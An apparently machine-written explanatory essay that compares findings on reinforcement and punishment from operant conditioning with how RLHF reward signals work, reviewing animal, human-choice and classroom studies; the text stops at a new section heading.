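# Approval versus punishment in training: what operant conditioning predicts for reward design in RLHF

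## Reinforcement, punishment and training on human ratings

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an animal's or a person's action make that action more or less frequent. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner turned it into an experimental science from the 1930s onwards. Animal trainers, teachers and parents have drawn on it ever since, usually as advice to reward good behaviour and not to punish bad behaviour.

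Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People judge a model's answers, and training then makes the kinds of answers they liked more probable and the kinds they disliked less probable. This resembles animal training, and some of the vocabulary comes directly from research on it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the machine-learning term "reward" to the study of operant conditioning. Whether animal trainers' advice also applies to RLHF is harder to discuss clearly, because "punishment" and "positive" each have more than one meaning here.

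### The rat and the lever

A generation before Skinner, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in a box with food just outside it. The cats found by trial and error the treadle that was the only way to open the gate, and they got out faster on each new trial. *Module 6*, a textbook chapter on operant conditioning, gives the rule that Thorndike drew from this, the law of effect. Under this law, an act becomes more likely in the same situation if its consequence is favourable and less likely if it is unfavourable.

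Skinner studied rats in a chamber with a lever and a food dispenser. A rat could press the lever at any time, so he measured learning by the rate of pressing. Suppose a rat that has never seen a lever presses it by accident five times an hour. The experimenter then sets the dispenser to drop a pellet after every press, and the rate climbs to hundreds an hour. The pellet is *reinforcement*, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Next, the experimenter wires the floor so that each press also delivers a shock, and the rate falls. The shock is *punishment*, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. Each has two forms, since a press can add something to the rat's situation or take something away.

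| | Pressing becomes more frequent | Pressing becomes less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| **The press adds something** | Positive reinforcement: a pellet drops | Positive punishment: the floor gives a shock |
| **The press removes something** | Negative reinforcement: a loud noise stops | Negative punishment: the food dish withdraws for a minute |

"Positive" and "negative" in this table refer to adding or removing a stimulus, not to good or bad. Adding and removing can be hard to tell apart. If a rat in a cold chamber presses a lever to switch on a heat lamp, this could be described as adding warmth or removing cold. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a review, reports a continuing debate over whether to drop the distinction. The distinction between making a behavior more frequent and making it less frequent doesn't have this problem, and it is the one that matters for training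 a model.

These definitions classify a consequence by its effect on behaviour, whatever the intention behind it. If a teacher scolds a pupil, and the pupil enjoys the attention and acts up more, the scolding was reinforcement. In a passage from *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 12*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner instead treated punishment as a procedure (withdrawing a positive reinforcer or presenting a negative one) and left open what it does to behaviour. Punishment can therefore fail on Skinner's definition but not on the textbook one, under which a consequence counts as punishment only if it makes the behaviour less frequent. On the textbook definition, the claim that reinforcement "works better" must be about how large the change in behaviour is, how long it lasts, or what else comes with it.

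An experimenter can also reduce a behaviour without adding a shock. If the experimenter disconnects the dispenser, the rat keeps pressing for a while and then slows, eventually to about the five presses an hour it began with. This decline is called *extinction*. In *differential reinforcement*, the experimenter adds a second lever and reinforces only presses on the right one, so the rat shifts its pressing to that lever. Skinner's teaching machine for schoolchildren worked this way, immediately reinforcing a correct answer and presenting the next problem, but doing nothing after a wrong answer.

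*Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* compares an omitted reward with an unpleasant puff of air. The air puff acted as a punisher for responding, while the omitted reward fitted better as a reinforcer for doing nothing, even though a rat that expected a pellet and gets none has arguably lost something. This is one group's interpretation, drawn from fitting reinforcement-learning models to behaviour, but it is a reason to distinguish withheld approval from active disapproval when the learner is a language model.

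Consequences need not follow every press. A rule under which only some instances of a behaviour receive the consequence is an *intermittent schedule*, and the common ones count either presses or time:

- On a fixed-ratio schedule the rat earns a pellet for a set number of presses. *Rats Lacking the Dopamine Transporter Display Inflexibility in Innate and Learned Behavior* describes rats that moved from one press per pellet to three and then five.
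- On a fixed-interval schedule the first press after a set time earns the pellet, and earlier presses earn nothing. In one version, from *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, the rat also had to press within ten seconds of the interval's end or lose the chance.
- Variable schedules do the same with a number or a time that changes around an average, so that the rat cannot tell which press will pay.

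Rats that have earned a pellet for every press tend to stop pressing sooner in extinction than rats on an intermittent schedule. Punishment can also work intermittently, even when the same act is still being reinforced. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, rats first learned to press two levers for food, and pressed both at about the same rate. Then every tenth press on one lever also delivered a shock to the feet, while both levers continued to deliver food. The rats came to press the shocked lever less than the safe one. When the experimenters later offered both levers together with the shocks turned off, the rats strongly preferred the one that had never shocked them. This result doesn't establish how the effect of punishment compares in size with that of a reward.

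### "Negative reinforcement" in two literatures

In psychology, negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. The usual classroom example is a car chime that stops when the driver fastens the seat belt, which makes the driver buckle up more often. People often confuse the term with punishment. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* attributes some animal trainers' confusion to the everyday sense of "negative". EBSCO's *Operant conditioning* labels time-outs as negative reinforcement, but a time-out is negative punishment, because it removes something pleasant to make a behaviour rarer. Even *a primer on operant conditioning*, by a neuroscientist with many years' experience of training rats and mice, uses the phrase for learning that makes a behaviour less probable.

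Some machine-learning papers follow this second usage. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) covers training on verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one. It divides the training into "positive sample reinforcement" (PSR), which makes correct responses more likely, and "negative sample reinforcement" (NSR), which makes wrong ones less likely. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise uses negative reinforcement to mean suppressing incorrect tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. By psychologists' definitions, both papers describe punishment. A reader who knows the term from psychology could wrongly conclude that language models benefit from the removal of something unpleasant, as when a seat-belt chime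 stops, although the papers study something closer to giving an animal a shock when it presses a lever.

True negative reinforcement is hard to find in ordinary RLHF because it requires an ongoing unpleasant condition that the behaviour ends. In the standard set-up, a model receives a prompt, produces one response and gets one score for it, so there is no such condition for the response to end.

### How RLHF works, step by step

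The usual recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Developers start with a base model, which can only continue text, and train it on example questions and answers (about 10,000 in Lambert's summary) until it responds like an assistant. The result is the starting model for training on human ratings.

*Sampling.* The developers give the model a prompt and draw two or more responses. The draw is random because a language model is a probability distribution over possible responses. In this role, the field calls the model the *policy*. In an example from the online *RLHF Book*, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One response bluntly tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run.

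*Raters* are people who judge responses for training, usually by saying which of two is better. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes other forms of judgement too. Raters may score a single response from one to five or mark how strongly they prefer one response to another, and users of a finished product may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point preference scale, but the developers still reduced each judgement to a winner and a loser. The winner is only better than the other response, since raters pick one even when both are wrong.

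*The reward model.* Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it, and no rater could judge every response that training produces. The developers therefore train a second language model, the *reward model*, to predict how a rater would score a response. The InstructGPT team used about 33,000 prompts for this. The standard version rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

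P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the warm response scores 1 and the blunt one 0, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the warm one 73% of the time. Training widens the gap between the scores a little when a rater picks the warm response, and narrows it by a larger step when a rater picks the blunt one, because the prediction was further off. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 11 and 10, or −4 and −5, also give 73%. The raters' choices therefore don't set a zero point, so they don't determine whether a mediocre answer gets a positive or negative score.

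In the policy update, the model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores each answer. A *policy gradient* method then adjusts the model's parameters. For each answer, it calculates the direction of change that would make that answer more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the score, usually after subtracting a reference value from it. The answer becomes more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Developers repeat this over many batches, and may ask raters to compare the updated model's answers.

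The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a policy that maximizes its scores without limit will find answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. They measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become, taken over responses drawn from the current policy. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight. With β at 0.1, a response that has become four times as probable as it was at the start carries a penalty of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.86. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Operant conditioning of a rat has no counterpart to this penalty, since the experimenter doesn't withhold food because the rat's behavior has changed too much.

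Training on human ratings uses approval and disapproval together. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the final stage as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of unfavoured ones. When a rater picks a warm response over a blunt one, the comparison lowers the blunt response's score even though the rater has not criticised it.

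### Three meanings of "positive-only"

This is why a proposal to train a model "only with positive feedback" is ambiguous. The phrase can refer to the rater, the numbers, or the data.

It may mean that **the rater never expresses disapproval**. For example, the interface might have a thumbs-up button but no thumbs-down, so a rater who dislikes an answer leaves it unmarked. This is the closest match to what a dog trainer means by the phrase. Because it is a rule for raters, it doesn't determine what the training software does with the unmarked answers.

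It may mean that **no reward is a negative number**. Lambert's introductory example of reinforcement learning is a thermostat that earns +1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The zero point of a reward scale is a convention, as it is for Bradley–Terry scores. Although a reward of 0 doesn't look like a punishment, it can make a response less likely once the software subtracts a reference value, such as the average reward for the prompt.

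Or it may mean that **the developers train only on approved responses**, so the rest have no direct effect on the update. The simplest case is rejection sampling. The model produces a batch of answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful versions, according to Lambert), the reward model ranks them, and the developers train the model to imitate the best ones. If four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the developers keep only the one with 0.7. This is *approved-only training*, which machine-learning researchers call PSR. In *rejected-only training*, or NSR, the policy changes only in response to answers judged bad.

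Any of these can occur without the others. Rejection sampling trains only on positive examples, yet its reward model may have learned from thousands of comparisons in which raters rejected an answer. Data from a thumbs-up-only interface can be used by a method that makes every unmarked answer less likely. A policy gradient method can also make the weakest answers less likely when every score is positive, as the four scores above are. An experiment on one kind of positive-only training is therefore not automatically evidence about another.

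### The argument from animal training

With these terms in place, the case for carrying the trainers' advice over to language models looks like this:

1. Reinforcing wanted behaviour works better than punishing unwanted behaviour.
2. The reasons for this also hold for a model under training.
3. A human rater delivers consequences much as a schedule does.
4. Therefore reward design should rely on approval.

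*Reinforcement and Punishment*, a chapter from an open psychology course, calls positive reinforcement the most effective way to teach a new behaviour and reports that psychologists and parenting experts today favour reinforcement over punishment. According to EBSCO, Skinner's similar claim helped to discredit harsh punishment in schools. The view has critics within behaviour analysis. *Negative effects of positive reinforcement* (2003) grants that most people regard positive reinforcement as the more desirable procedure, but calls this "a crude test" and points to experiments in which positive reinforcement itself had aversive functions. The claim that reinforcement changes behaviour more than punishment does is also separate from the claim that it is kinder or wiser, though a parent has reason to care about both.

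Whether the advice to prefer reward over punishment applies to models depends on why reward works better in children. One possible reason is that punishment teaches fear. The textbook chapter warns that a child may come to fear the parent who punishes, or to avoid school because of a teacher, and that children whose parents spank them may become more aggressive. If fear is the main reason, the advice carries over only if something in a model plays the same role as fear in a child. Another possible reason is that a punished learner finds out what not to do, but not what to do instead. That problem could affect any learner with many options, whether or not it can be afraid. The shared history of the two fields does not establish which reason is correct. *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, an explainer from the Harvard Gazette, begins its account of how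 such models learn with Skinner's rat, but methods with a common origin can still work through quite different mechanisms.

The argument assumes that raters and the reward model together behave enough like a food dispenser wired to a lever for findings about the dispenser to be informative about RLHF. People who make the argument leave this assumption unstated more often than any other. Nearly everything known about schedules comes from apparatus that delivers the pellet or the shock exactly when the program requires it, and the *Module 6* chapter stresses that a consequence works best when it follows the act at once and depends on that act alone. A human rater has opinions and may tire or misjudge an answer. The rater's verdict also usually reaches the policy through the reward model, which has generalised from judgements of other responses to other prompts.

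The conclusion, "rely on approval", is ambiguous in the same three ways as "positive-only". It could be advice about which button raters should press, what reward scale engineers should use, or which responses to train on, and the premises might support only one of these.

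## Whether reward changes behaviour more than punishment does

The claim that reinforcement works better than punishment could mean that a reward changes behaviour more than a punishment of the same size, that the change lasts longer, or that a reward gives the learner more information about what to do. These effects need not occur together. A severe shock might stop a rat from pressing a lever within a minute, but the effect might wear off within a week, and the shock might give the rat no information about where else to find food. The oldest experiments are mostly about how long the effect lasts.

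### Thorndike, Skinner and Estes on recovery

Thorndike's original law of effect treated reward and punishment as having equal and opposite effects. He abandoned the punishment half in the early 1930s, after experiments in which people guessed answers, such as which of five English words translated an unfamiliar Spanish one, and were told "right" or "wrong". Hearing "right" made people much more likely to repeat a guess, but hearing "wrong" did little to discourage them. Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, summarises the revised position that rewards strengthen the preceding response directly, whereas punishments act only indirectly, by making behaviour more variable. Estes also notes that these punishments were mild, since they caused little or no pain and people were usually just told that they had made a mistake.

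Skinner's own experiment, published in 1938, used a very mild physical punishment. He stopped giving rats food for pressing a lever, and for the first few minutes the lever slapped some rats' paws whenever they pressed it. These rats slowed down sharply. Once the slapping stopped they sped up again, and in the end they had pressed the lever about as many times as the rats that were never slapped. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, Skinner accepted that severe punishment has an immediate effect, but held that in the long run punishment "does not actually eliminate behavior from a repertoire".

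William Estes, who worked with Skinner, wondered whether a harsher punishment would match the effect of a reward. In experiments published in 1944, he gave rats an electric shock immediately after each lever press. The shocks reliably suppressed pressing, and stronger shocks or a longer period of punishment suppressed it more and for longer. So far, punishment seemed to weaken behaviour just as reward strengthens it.

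The exception was what happened afterwards. In one experiment, rats earned food on a four-minute fixed-interval schedule, some for one hour and some for five. Estes then turned off the food for everyone. For the first forty minutes of this extinction he also shocked two of the groups for every press, while a control group got neither food nor shocks. On the next four days all the rats had an hour in the chamber with no food and no shocks. The control group pressed less each day. If punishment had simply weakened the habit, as extinction does, the shocked rats should have kept declining too, from a lower starting point. Instead their pressing recovered. One group caught up with the control group and the other overtook it. (The rats that overtook had trained for five hours against the control group's one, so they might well have pressed more in extinction anyway. The recovery is better evidence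 than the overtaking.)

Estes suspected that the shocks had made the lever and the chamber frightening, and that the rats would press again as the fear faded. He tested this by punishing two groups for ten minutes, then putting one back in the chamber for two hours with the lever removed, so that those rats could get used to the place without shocks. Their pressing recovered much faster than the other group's. Shocks that arrived regardless of what the rat did produced similar suppression and recovery.

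Together, these results suggested that reward builds a habit, whereas punishment only holds it down for a while.

### Whether reward lasts any longer

Recovery after punishment counts against punishment only if the effects of reward last longer. The experiments above didn't test that, because they measured only what happens when punishment stops. The equivalent test for reward is to disconnect the food dispenser, after which the rat's pressing also gradually returns to its original rate. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, made the same point about single events, noting that although one punisher may reduce responding only temporarily, the increase from one reinforcer is temporary too.

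In a 1966 review of punishment, Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested that the shock in Estes's experiment may have become a signal that food was unavailable, so the rat had a reason to try the lever again when the shocks stopped. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues tested this in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (2023), using three groups of rats over four phases. In the first phase, two groups received food and shocks together, and the third received food alone. The experimenters then withheld food from all three groups and switched the shocks on or off at different points. They found some evidence of signalling in the third group, whose shocks began just as the food ended. The other results fitted a simpler account, in which pressing fell when shocks began and rose when they stopped because shocks are unpleasant. Shahan and colleagues accept that punishment often has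 only temporary effects. But they reject the inference that reinforcement and punishment are therefore asymmetrical, because it relies on what they consider a false assumption, that reinforcement directly strengthens behaviour.

Estes himself had come to a similar view by 1967. He judged the effects of reward and punishment to be "essentially symmetrical", but still thought punishment needed a separate process to explain it.

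According to Azrin and Holz's review, punishment suppresses behaviour strongly when it is intense, immediate and consistent, and when the animal has another way to get what it wants. Later research supports these conditions, with some complications.

How much punishment suppresses behaviour depends most on its intensity. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, report that very weak shocks don't suppress pressing at all, moderate ones suppress it partly (sometimes less and less as the animal gets used to them), and severe ones stop it completely and permanently. *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962) describes hungry rats that stopped pressing for food after punishment and still weren't pressing two weeks later. When the experimenters then withheld food from four of the rats for 47 and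 then 71 hours, instead of the usual 23, only one started pressing again. Skinner's paw-slapping lever was too mild a punishment to reveal such an effect.

Punishment works better when it is immediate and consistent. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that if a tone sounds between the press and the shock, the rat may be slower to learn that pressing is the problem, because the tone predicts the shock better than the press does. Punishment can still have an effect when it is rare. According to Klapes (2016), in *Testing the Validity of a Matching Law-Based Estimation of Punishment Sensitivity*, Azrin, Holz and Hake found in 1963 that shocking pigeons for only every thousandth peck significantly reduced pecking. In Azrin and Holz's everyday example, the punishment is both immediate and consistent, because a child who rolls off a bed always hits the floor at once.

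An alternative source of reward matters because a punished act usually still earns a reward. A rat that presses for food despite the shocks may have no other source of food. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats that could also earn sugar by poking their noses into a hole were better able to hold back from cocaine when seeking or taking it was sometimes punished. Increasing the reward for the punished act has the opposite effect. Klapes cites two experiments from the 1960s in which punishment suppressed responding less when the responding earned food at a higher rate.

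Even so, punished behaviour returns in many ordinary conditions. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that it often returns quickly once punishment stops. It can also return when the surroundings change. Rats learned to press in one chamber and were punished for it in a second. They started pressing again in the first chamber, and also in a third that they had never seen. Extinction has the same limitation, so punishment is no worse than withholding reward in this respect. But someone who punishes an act mildly and leaves its reward in place should expect to keep punishing it.

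The effects of reward therefore do not generally last longer than those of punishment. Both usually have to continue for the change in behaviour to last. Severe punishment is an exception, because its effects can persist after it stops.

### Measuring a gain against a loss

Comparing the strength of reward and punishment requires a common unit. A food pellet and an electric shock have no obvious common measure, so an experimenter can make either one look stronger by changing the size of the pellet or the current. Money avoids this problem because people can gain or lose the same amount, such as four cents.

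The usual tool for such comparisons comes from experiments on choice. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons with two keys to peck divided their pecks between them in roughly the proportion in which the keys delivered food. Researchers now use a more flexible version, the generalised matching law:

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b

B1 and B2 are the rates of responding on the two options, and R1 and R2 are the rates of reinforcement each one yields. The exponent a is sensitivity, which measures how closely the split in behaviour follows the split in rewards. When a = 1, the two ratios change in exact proportion, and when a = 0, the split in behaviour doesn't depend on the rewards. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives about 0.8 as typical of animals. The term b is bias, a constant preference for option 1 that the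 reward rates don't explain, and b = 1 means there is no bias.

Suppose the left key yields 40 pellets an hour and the right key 10. With a = 0.8 and no bias (b = 1), the pigeon pecks left about three times as often as right, because 4 to the power 0.8 is about 3. If something about the left key reduced b to one-third, the pigeon would peck the two keys about equally. Bias can therefore measure how much punishment on one key reduces pecking there relative to the other key.

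Rasmussen and Newland used it this way in 2008. Five people worked on a computer task with two options that each paid four cents at unpredictable intervals. In one condition, one option also cost them four cents from time to time. The participants showed almost no bias without the losses, but when losses were added, b fell to about a third of its former value, a threefold bias towards the option without losses. Rasmussen and Newland concluded that losing a penny punishes about three times as much as earning one reinforces.

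This would make punishment the stronger consequence, but the number could also reflect a difference in net gains (gains minus losses). Suppose two options each pay three points a minute, and one also loses two points a minute. A person who weighs losses and gains equally nets one point a minute from that option and three from the other, and may shift threefold without being especially sensitive to losses. To check for this, Rasmussen and Newland recalculated the bias using net gains, and it barely changed. With so few participants, though, the result needed a replication.

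Klapes attempted a replication with students who won and lost points. Of 49 possible estimates of the loss-to-gain ratio, only five came from data that the matching law fitted well enough to use: 0.11, 1.64, 1.95, 2.84 and 2.86. A ratio of 0.11 would mean that losses attracted the person. The estimates also used gains without subtracting losses, and the schedules arranged about two losses for every three gains. If a loss took away as many points as a gain added, a person who weighted them equally would still produce a ratio between about 2 and 3, depending on a. So the replication doesn't show that losses count for more than gains. Part of the difficulty was that many students worked out which side carried the losses and avoided it entirely, which left no ratio to analyse.

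A separate literature in economics and psychology covers *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain when choosing between gambles. Klapes reports that losses typically weigh about twice as much as gains. In a 2001 review, Rozin and Royzman accepted loss aversion in general but found that plain gains and losses of money didn't reliably show it.

### Whether reward and punishment share a scale

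All these ratios assume that some number of punishers cancels one reinforcer. Two models of punished choice make that assumption in different ways. In the *subtractive* model, a punisher cancels some of the reward for the same option. In the *competitive* model (also called additive), it adds to the attraction of the other option. If P1 and P2 are the rates of punishment, and q is the weight of one punisher relative to one reinforcer, the simplest versions are:

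Subtractive: B1/B2 = (R1 − qP1) / (R2 − qP2)

Competitive: B1/B2 = (R1 + qP2) / (R2 + qP1)

The models make opposite predictions when an experimenter adds the same amount of punishment to two unequal options. For example, one key might yield 60 pellets an hour and another 20, with q = 1.

| Shocks per hour on each key | Preference for the richer key, subtractive model | Preference for the richer key, competitive model |
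|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 15 | 9 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

Lie and Alsop (2007), in *Reinforcement and Punishment in Behavioral Models of Signal Detection*, review tests of the subtractive and competitive models. Two animal experiments from 1980, by de Villiers and by Farley, compared the models' predictions directly, and in both the animals moved towards the richer option, as the subtractive model predicts. Critchfield and colleagues ran the first such comparison with people in 2003. Students clicked a mouse to gain money on two options and sometimes lost money, and the subtractive model described their choices better. But in Lie and Alsop's own preliminary results, the competitive model fitted better when students were punished for errors in judging whether a grid held more blue or more yellow objects.

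More recent work has found evidence against both models. Fontes (2025), in *Punishment and dynamic choice*, divided each session into seven unannounced parts, each with a different reward ratio. Adding equal punishment to both options increased preference for the richer one, but raising the rate of punishment did not increase that preference correspondingly, as it should have according to the middle column of the table. Klapes (2025), in *A contemporary quantitative model for continuous choice under reinforcing and punishing contingencies*, put 30 people through 36 pairs of schedules and compared five models of punishment: two subtractive, two competitive and one based on the "concatenated" matching law. In a concatenated law, each feature of the consequences enters as its own ratio with its own exponent, and the ratios are multiplied together. The comparison strongly favoured the concatenated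 model, which had a statistical weight of 0.99 out of 1. Klapes's dissertation, *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, had earlier found conflicting results from two kinds of test, and traced the conflict to weak punishment in one experiment.

If this model is right, it may be a mistake to ask how many gains equal one loss. A person can have separate sensitivities to the distribution of rewards and the distribution of punishments, with no fixed ratio equating gains with losses.

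A 2015 experiment by Kubanek and colleagues also supports this. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Study Finds Punishment May Guide Behavior More Effectively Than Reward*, people tended to repeat a choice after a reward and avoid it after a penalty. Larger rewards led to more repetition, but larger penalties did not lead to more avoidance. Kubanek and colleagues concluded that neither effect could plausibly be a rescaled version of the other. An experimenter could therefore change which effect looks stronger just by changing the stakes, since only the effect of reward grows with them.

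In the conference poster *Asymmetry Between Loss and Gain and its Relation to Experiential Avoidance*, Carreiro and Costa (2026) draw a similar conclusion from five studies. They describe loss avoidance as all-or-nothing, whatever the size of the threat. This can't be true of every punishment, because Estes's rats pressed less as the shocks got stronger. It may hold for modest losses that a person can avoid by choosing something else, as many of Klapes's students did.

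Punishment also did well in a task where people had to correct a movement. In experiments of this kind, people reach for a target while a screen shows their hand in a slightly rotated position, so they must learn to adjust their aim, and they win or lose small sums as they go. *Punishment leads to greater sensorimotor learning but less movement variability* (Roth, 2024) found more learning with punishment than with reward. These results don't show that punishment is stronger in general, but tasks that measure reward and punishment in the same units give little support to the opposite claim, that a reward changes behaviour more than a punishment of equal size.

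### What each consequence tells the learner

Reward and punishment should be equally informative in an experiment with only two options, because a learner punished for collecting a mushroom can infer that leaving it was right. With more options, reward may be more informative, because a punished learner still has to find out what to do instead.

In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011) had 46 people learn whether to act or do nothing when shown each picture of a mushroom. The correct response usually gained them 20 euro cents, and the wrong one usually lost them the same amount, so a loss was as informative as a gain. But people tended to repeat a response after winning and didn't reliably switch after losing. The model that best described their choices needed separate strengths for rewards and punishments, and the reward strength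 was larger. So people can favour reward even when it carries no more information than punishment, the opposite of what Rasmussen and Newland reported.

In the value learning task, people repeatedly choose between two images. In a win pair, one image wins a point 80% of the time and the other 20%. In a loss pair, one image loses a point 80% of the time and the other 20%. Although the design looks symmetrical, Lin, Cabrera-Haro and Reuter-Lorenz pooled several such experiments in 2020 and found that people learned to pick the better image more often in win pairs than in loss pairs. This difference has a mechanical explanation.

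A standard learning model reproduces this pattern with no special treatment of losses. The model keeps an estimate of each image's value, starting at zero. After each choice it moves the chosen image's estimate part of the way towards the outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. The model usually chooses the image with the higher estimate, but sometimes tries the other. The probability follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a factor β that makes choices more or less decisive:

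P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(estimate of A − estimate of B))

With α = 0.25 and β = 9, the model soon gains a point from the better image in the win pair, so it chooses that image again, and its estimate of the image's value rises towards the true average of 0.8. The model rarely chooses the other image, so that estimate stays near zero. With a gap of about 0.8, the model picks the better image more than 99% of the time.

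If the model tries the worse image in the loss pair and loses a point, its estimate for that image drops from 0 to −0.25, still far from the true average of −0.8. The model then switches to the better image, whose estimate settles near its true average of −0.2. The two estimates differ by only 0.05, so the model picks the better image just 61% of the time. The estimate for the worse image can be corrected only if the model picks that image again. A second loss there lowers the estimate to about −0.44 and raises the better image's share of choices to 89%. The model therefore gets less evidence about a bad option it avoids than about a good option it keeps choosing. Choosing the values of α and β that earn the most points shrinks the difference between the pairs but doesn't remove it.

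This result depends on the starting estimate of zero. Subtracting one point from every outcome turns the win pair into the loss pair, because a gain of one becomes zero and zero becomes a loss of one. A model that started with an estimate of −1 for each option in the loss pair would therefore learn it exactly as well as it learns the win pair from zero. The advantage of the win pair here comes from the learner's expectations and which options it tries, not from rewards having a stronger effect than losses.

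Learning from losses can also interfere with learning from wins. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* describes experiments in which the same option appeared in both win and loss pairs, and learning to avoid losses made people worse at learning which option brought rewards. In that task, punishment was generally associated with more exploration, and reward with sticking to a known good option.

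When there are more than two options, reward can give more information than punishment, whatever the learner's habits. In Thorndike's guessing experiments, for example, someone with no idea which of five English words is correct gives each a 20% chance. "Right" raises the chosen word to 100%, while "wrong" eliminates it but raises each of the other four only to 25%. With a thousand words to choose from, "wrong" would give the person almost no information. This difference could explain at least part of what Thorndike saw, even if the mind handles reward and punishment in the same way.

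Of the three claims, only the claim that reward changes behaviour more than punishment does is true, and only for a learner who has many options and is usually wrong. Suppose the same person has studied, and now gives one of the five words a 90% chance and the others 2.5% each. Hearing "right" raises the favourite only from 90% to 100%, while hearing "wrong" drops it to zero and raises each of the others from 2.5% to 25%.

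## Programmes that rely on praise or reward alone

Laboratory experiments compare one consequence with another, but in practice a teacher or dog trainer must decide whether to use punishment at all. Researchers have tested this choice directly in classrooms, clinics and dog-training fields. Most of the groups are tiny, often fewer than ten children or dogs, so many experiments compare the same participant's behaviour under different arrangements.

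### Praise and reprimands in the classroom

The psychologist Susan O'Leary and colleagues ran a series of classroom experiments in the 1980s, mostly with children who had behavioural difficulties. In four experiments published in 1984, Rosén, O'Leary and others found that the children behaved just as well when praise and other rewards stopped, as long as teachers kept using some mild negative consequences. But these experiments began well into the school year, when the children already knew the routine, and praise might have mattered while they were learning it.

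In *Effects of Reprimands and Praise on Appropriate Behavior in the Classroom*, Acker and O'Leary (1987) studied nine children from the first day of a new summer reading class. Observers behind a one-way mirror watched each child in ten-second intervals. An interval counted as off-task if the child called out, daydreamed or left the seat without permission at any point. The teacher's reprimands were calm, quiet, specific and immediate. She gave marks and corrections in a neutral voice throughout, and changed only her use of reprimands and praise.

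| Length of phase | Reprimands | Praise | Intervals on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Yes | None | 75% |
| 5 days | Yes | Some | 75% |
| 3 days | Yes | A little more | 76% |
| 3 days | No | None | 50% |
| 4 days | No | Frequent | 51% |
| 3 days | Yes | Frequent | 80% |

Praise alone did no better on average than ignoring everything. The children improved for two days and then got much worse. Acker and O'Leary suggest that they at first took the praise as a sign that the teacher was watching again and might reprimand them, and then learned that she wouldn't. About one reprimand per child every 25 minutes was enough to keep the class working. Without reprimands, the children also finished fewer word problems and became more aggressive, and the teacher sometimes had to stop them from twisting arms and shooting rubber bands.

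The experiment involved only one class, which went through the phases in one order. The four days of praise alone came straight after three days in which the children had learned that they could misbehave without penalty, which is a hard time to start relying on praise. The experiment also doesn't show that praise is useless alongside reprimands, since children who are already on task 75% of the time may not have much room to improve.

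Praise is also a weak reward for some children. In *The efficacy of an all-positive approach to classroom management*, Pfiffner, Rosén and O'Leary (1985) tried stronger rewards with eight second- and third-graders who had behaviour problems. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of the paper for practitioners, praise alone did almost nothing, and the all-positive approach needed individualised rewards to work.

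That success might still have depended on punishment the children had experienced earlier. Pfiffner and O'Leary (1987), in *The Efficacy of All-Positive Management as a Function of the Prior Use*, tested this with eight first- to third-graders who had no history of negative consequences in the class. Even the enhanced rewards failed to keep the children's attention to work or their accuracy at an acceptable level. Both rose immediately when the teacher added negative consequences. After she gradually withdrew these, a mainly positive approach seemed to maintain the gains. In this class, then, rewards could maintain good behaviour but hadn't been able to establish it, which is roughly the reverse of the usual advice to teach with rewards.

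Similarly, the meta-analysis *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* found that time-outs, ignoring and, to some extent, reprimands made children more compliant straight away, while the effects of praise varied widely between studies.

When praise fails, one likely reason is that misbehaviour has its own rewards. Rosén and colleagues noticed that classmates' reactions to misbehaviour had a powerful effect in their experiments. Praising a child for working doesn't stop classmates from laughing when the child misbehaves, so the praise has to compete with their laughter.

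### Teaching a child to ask

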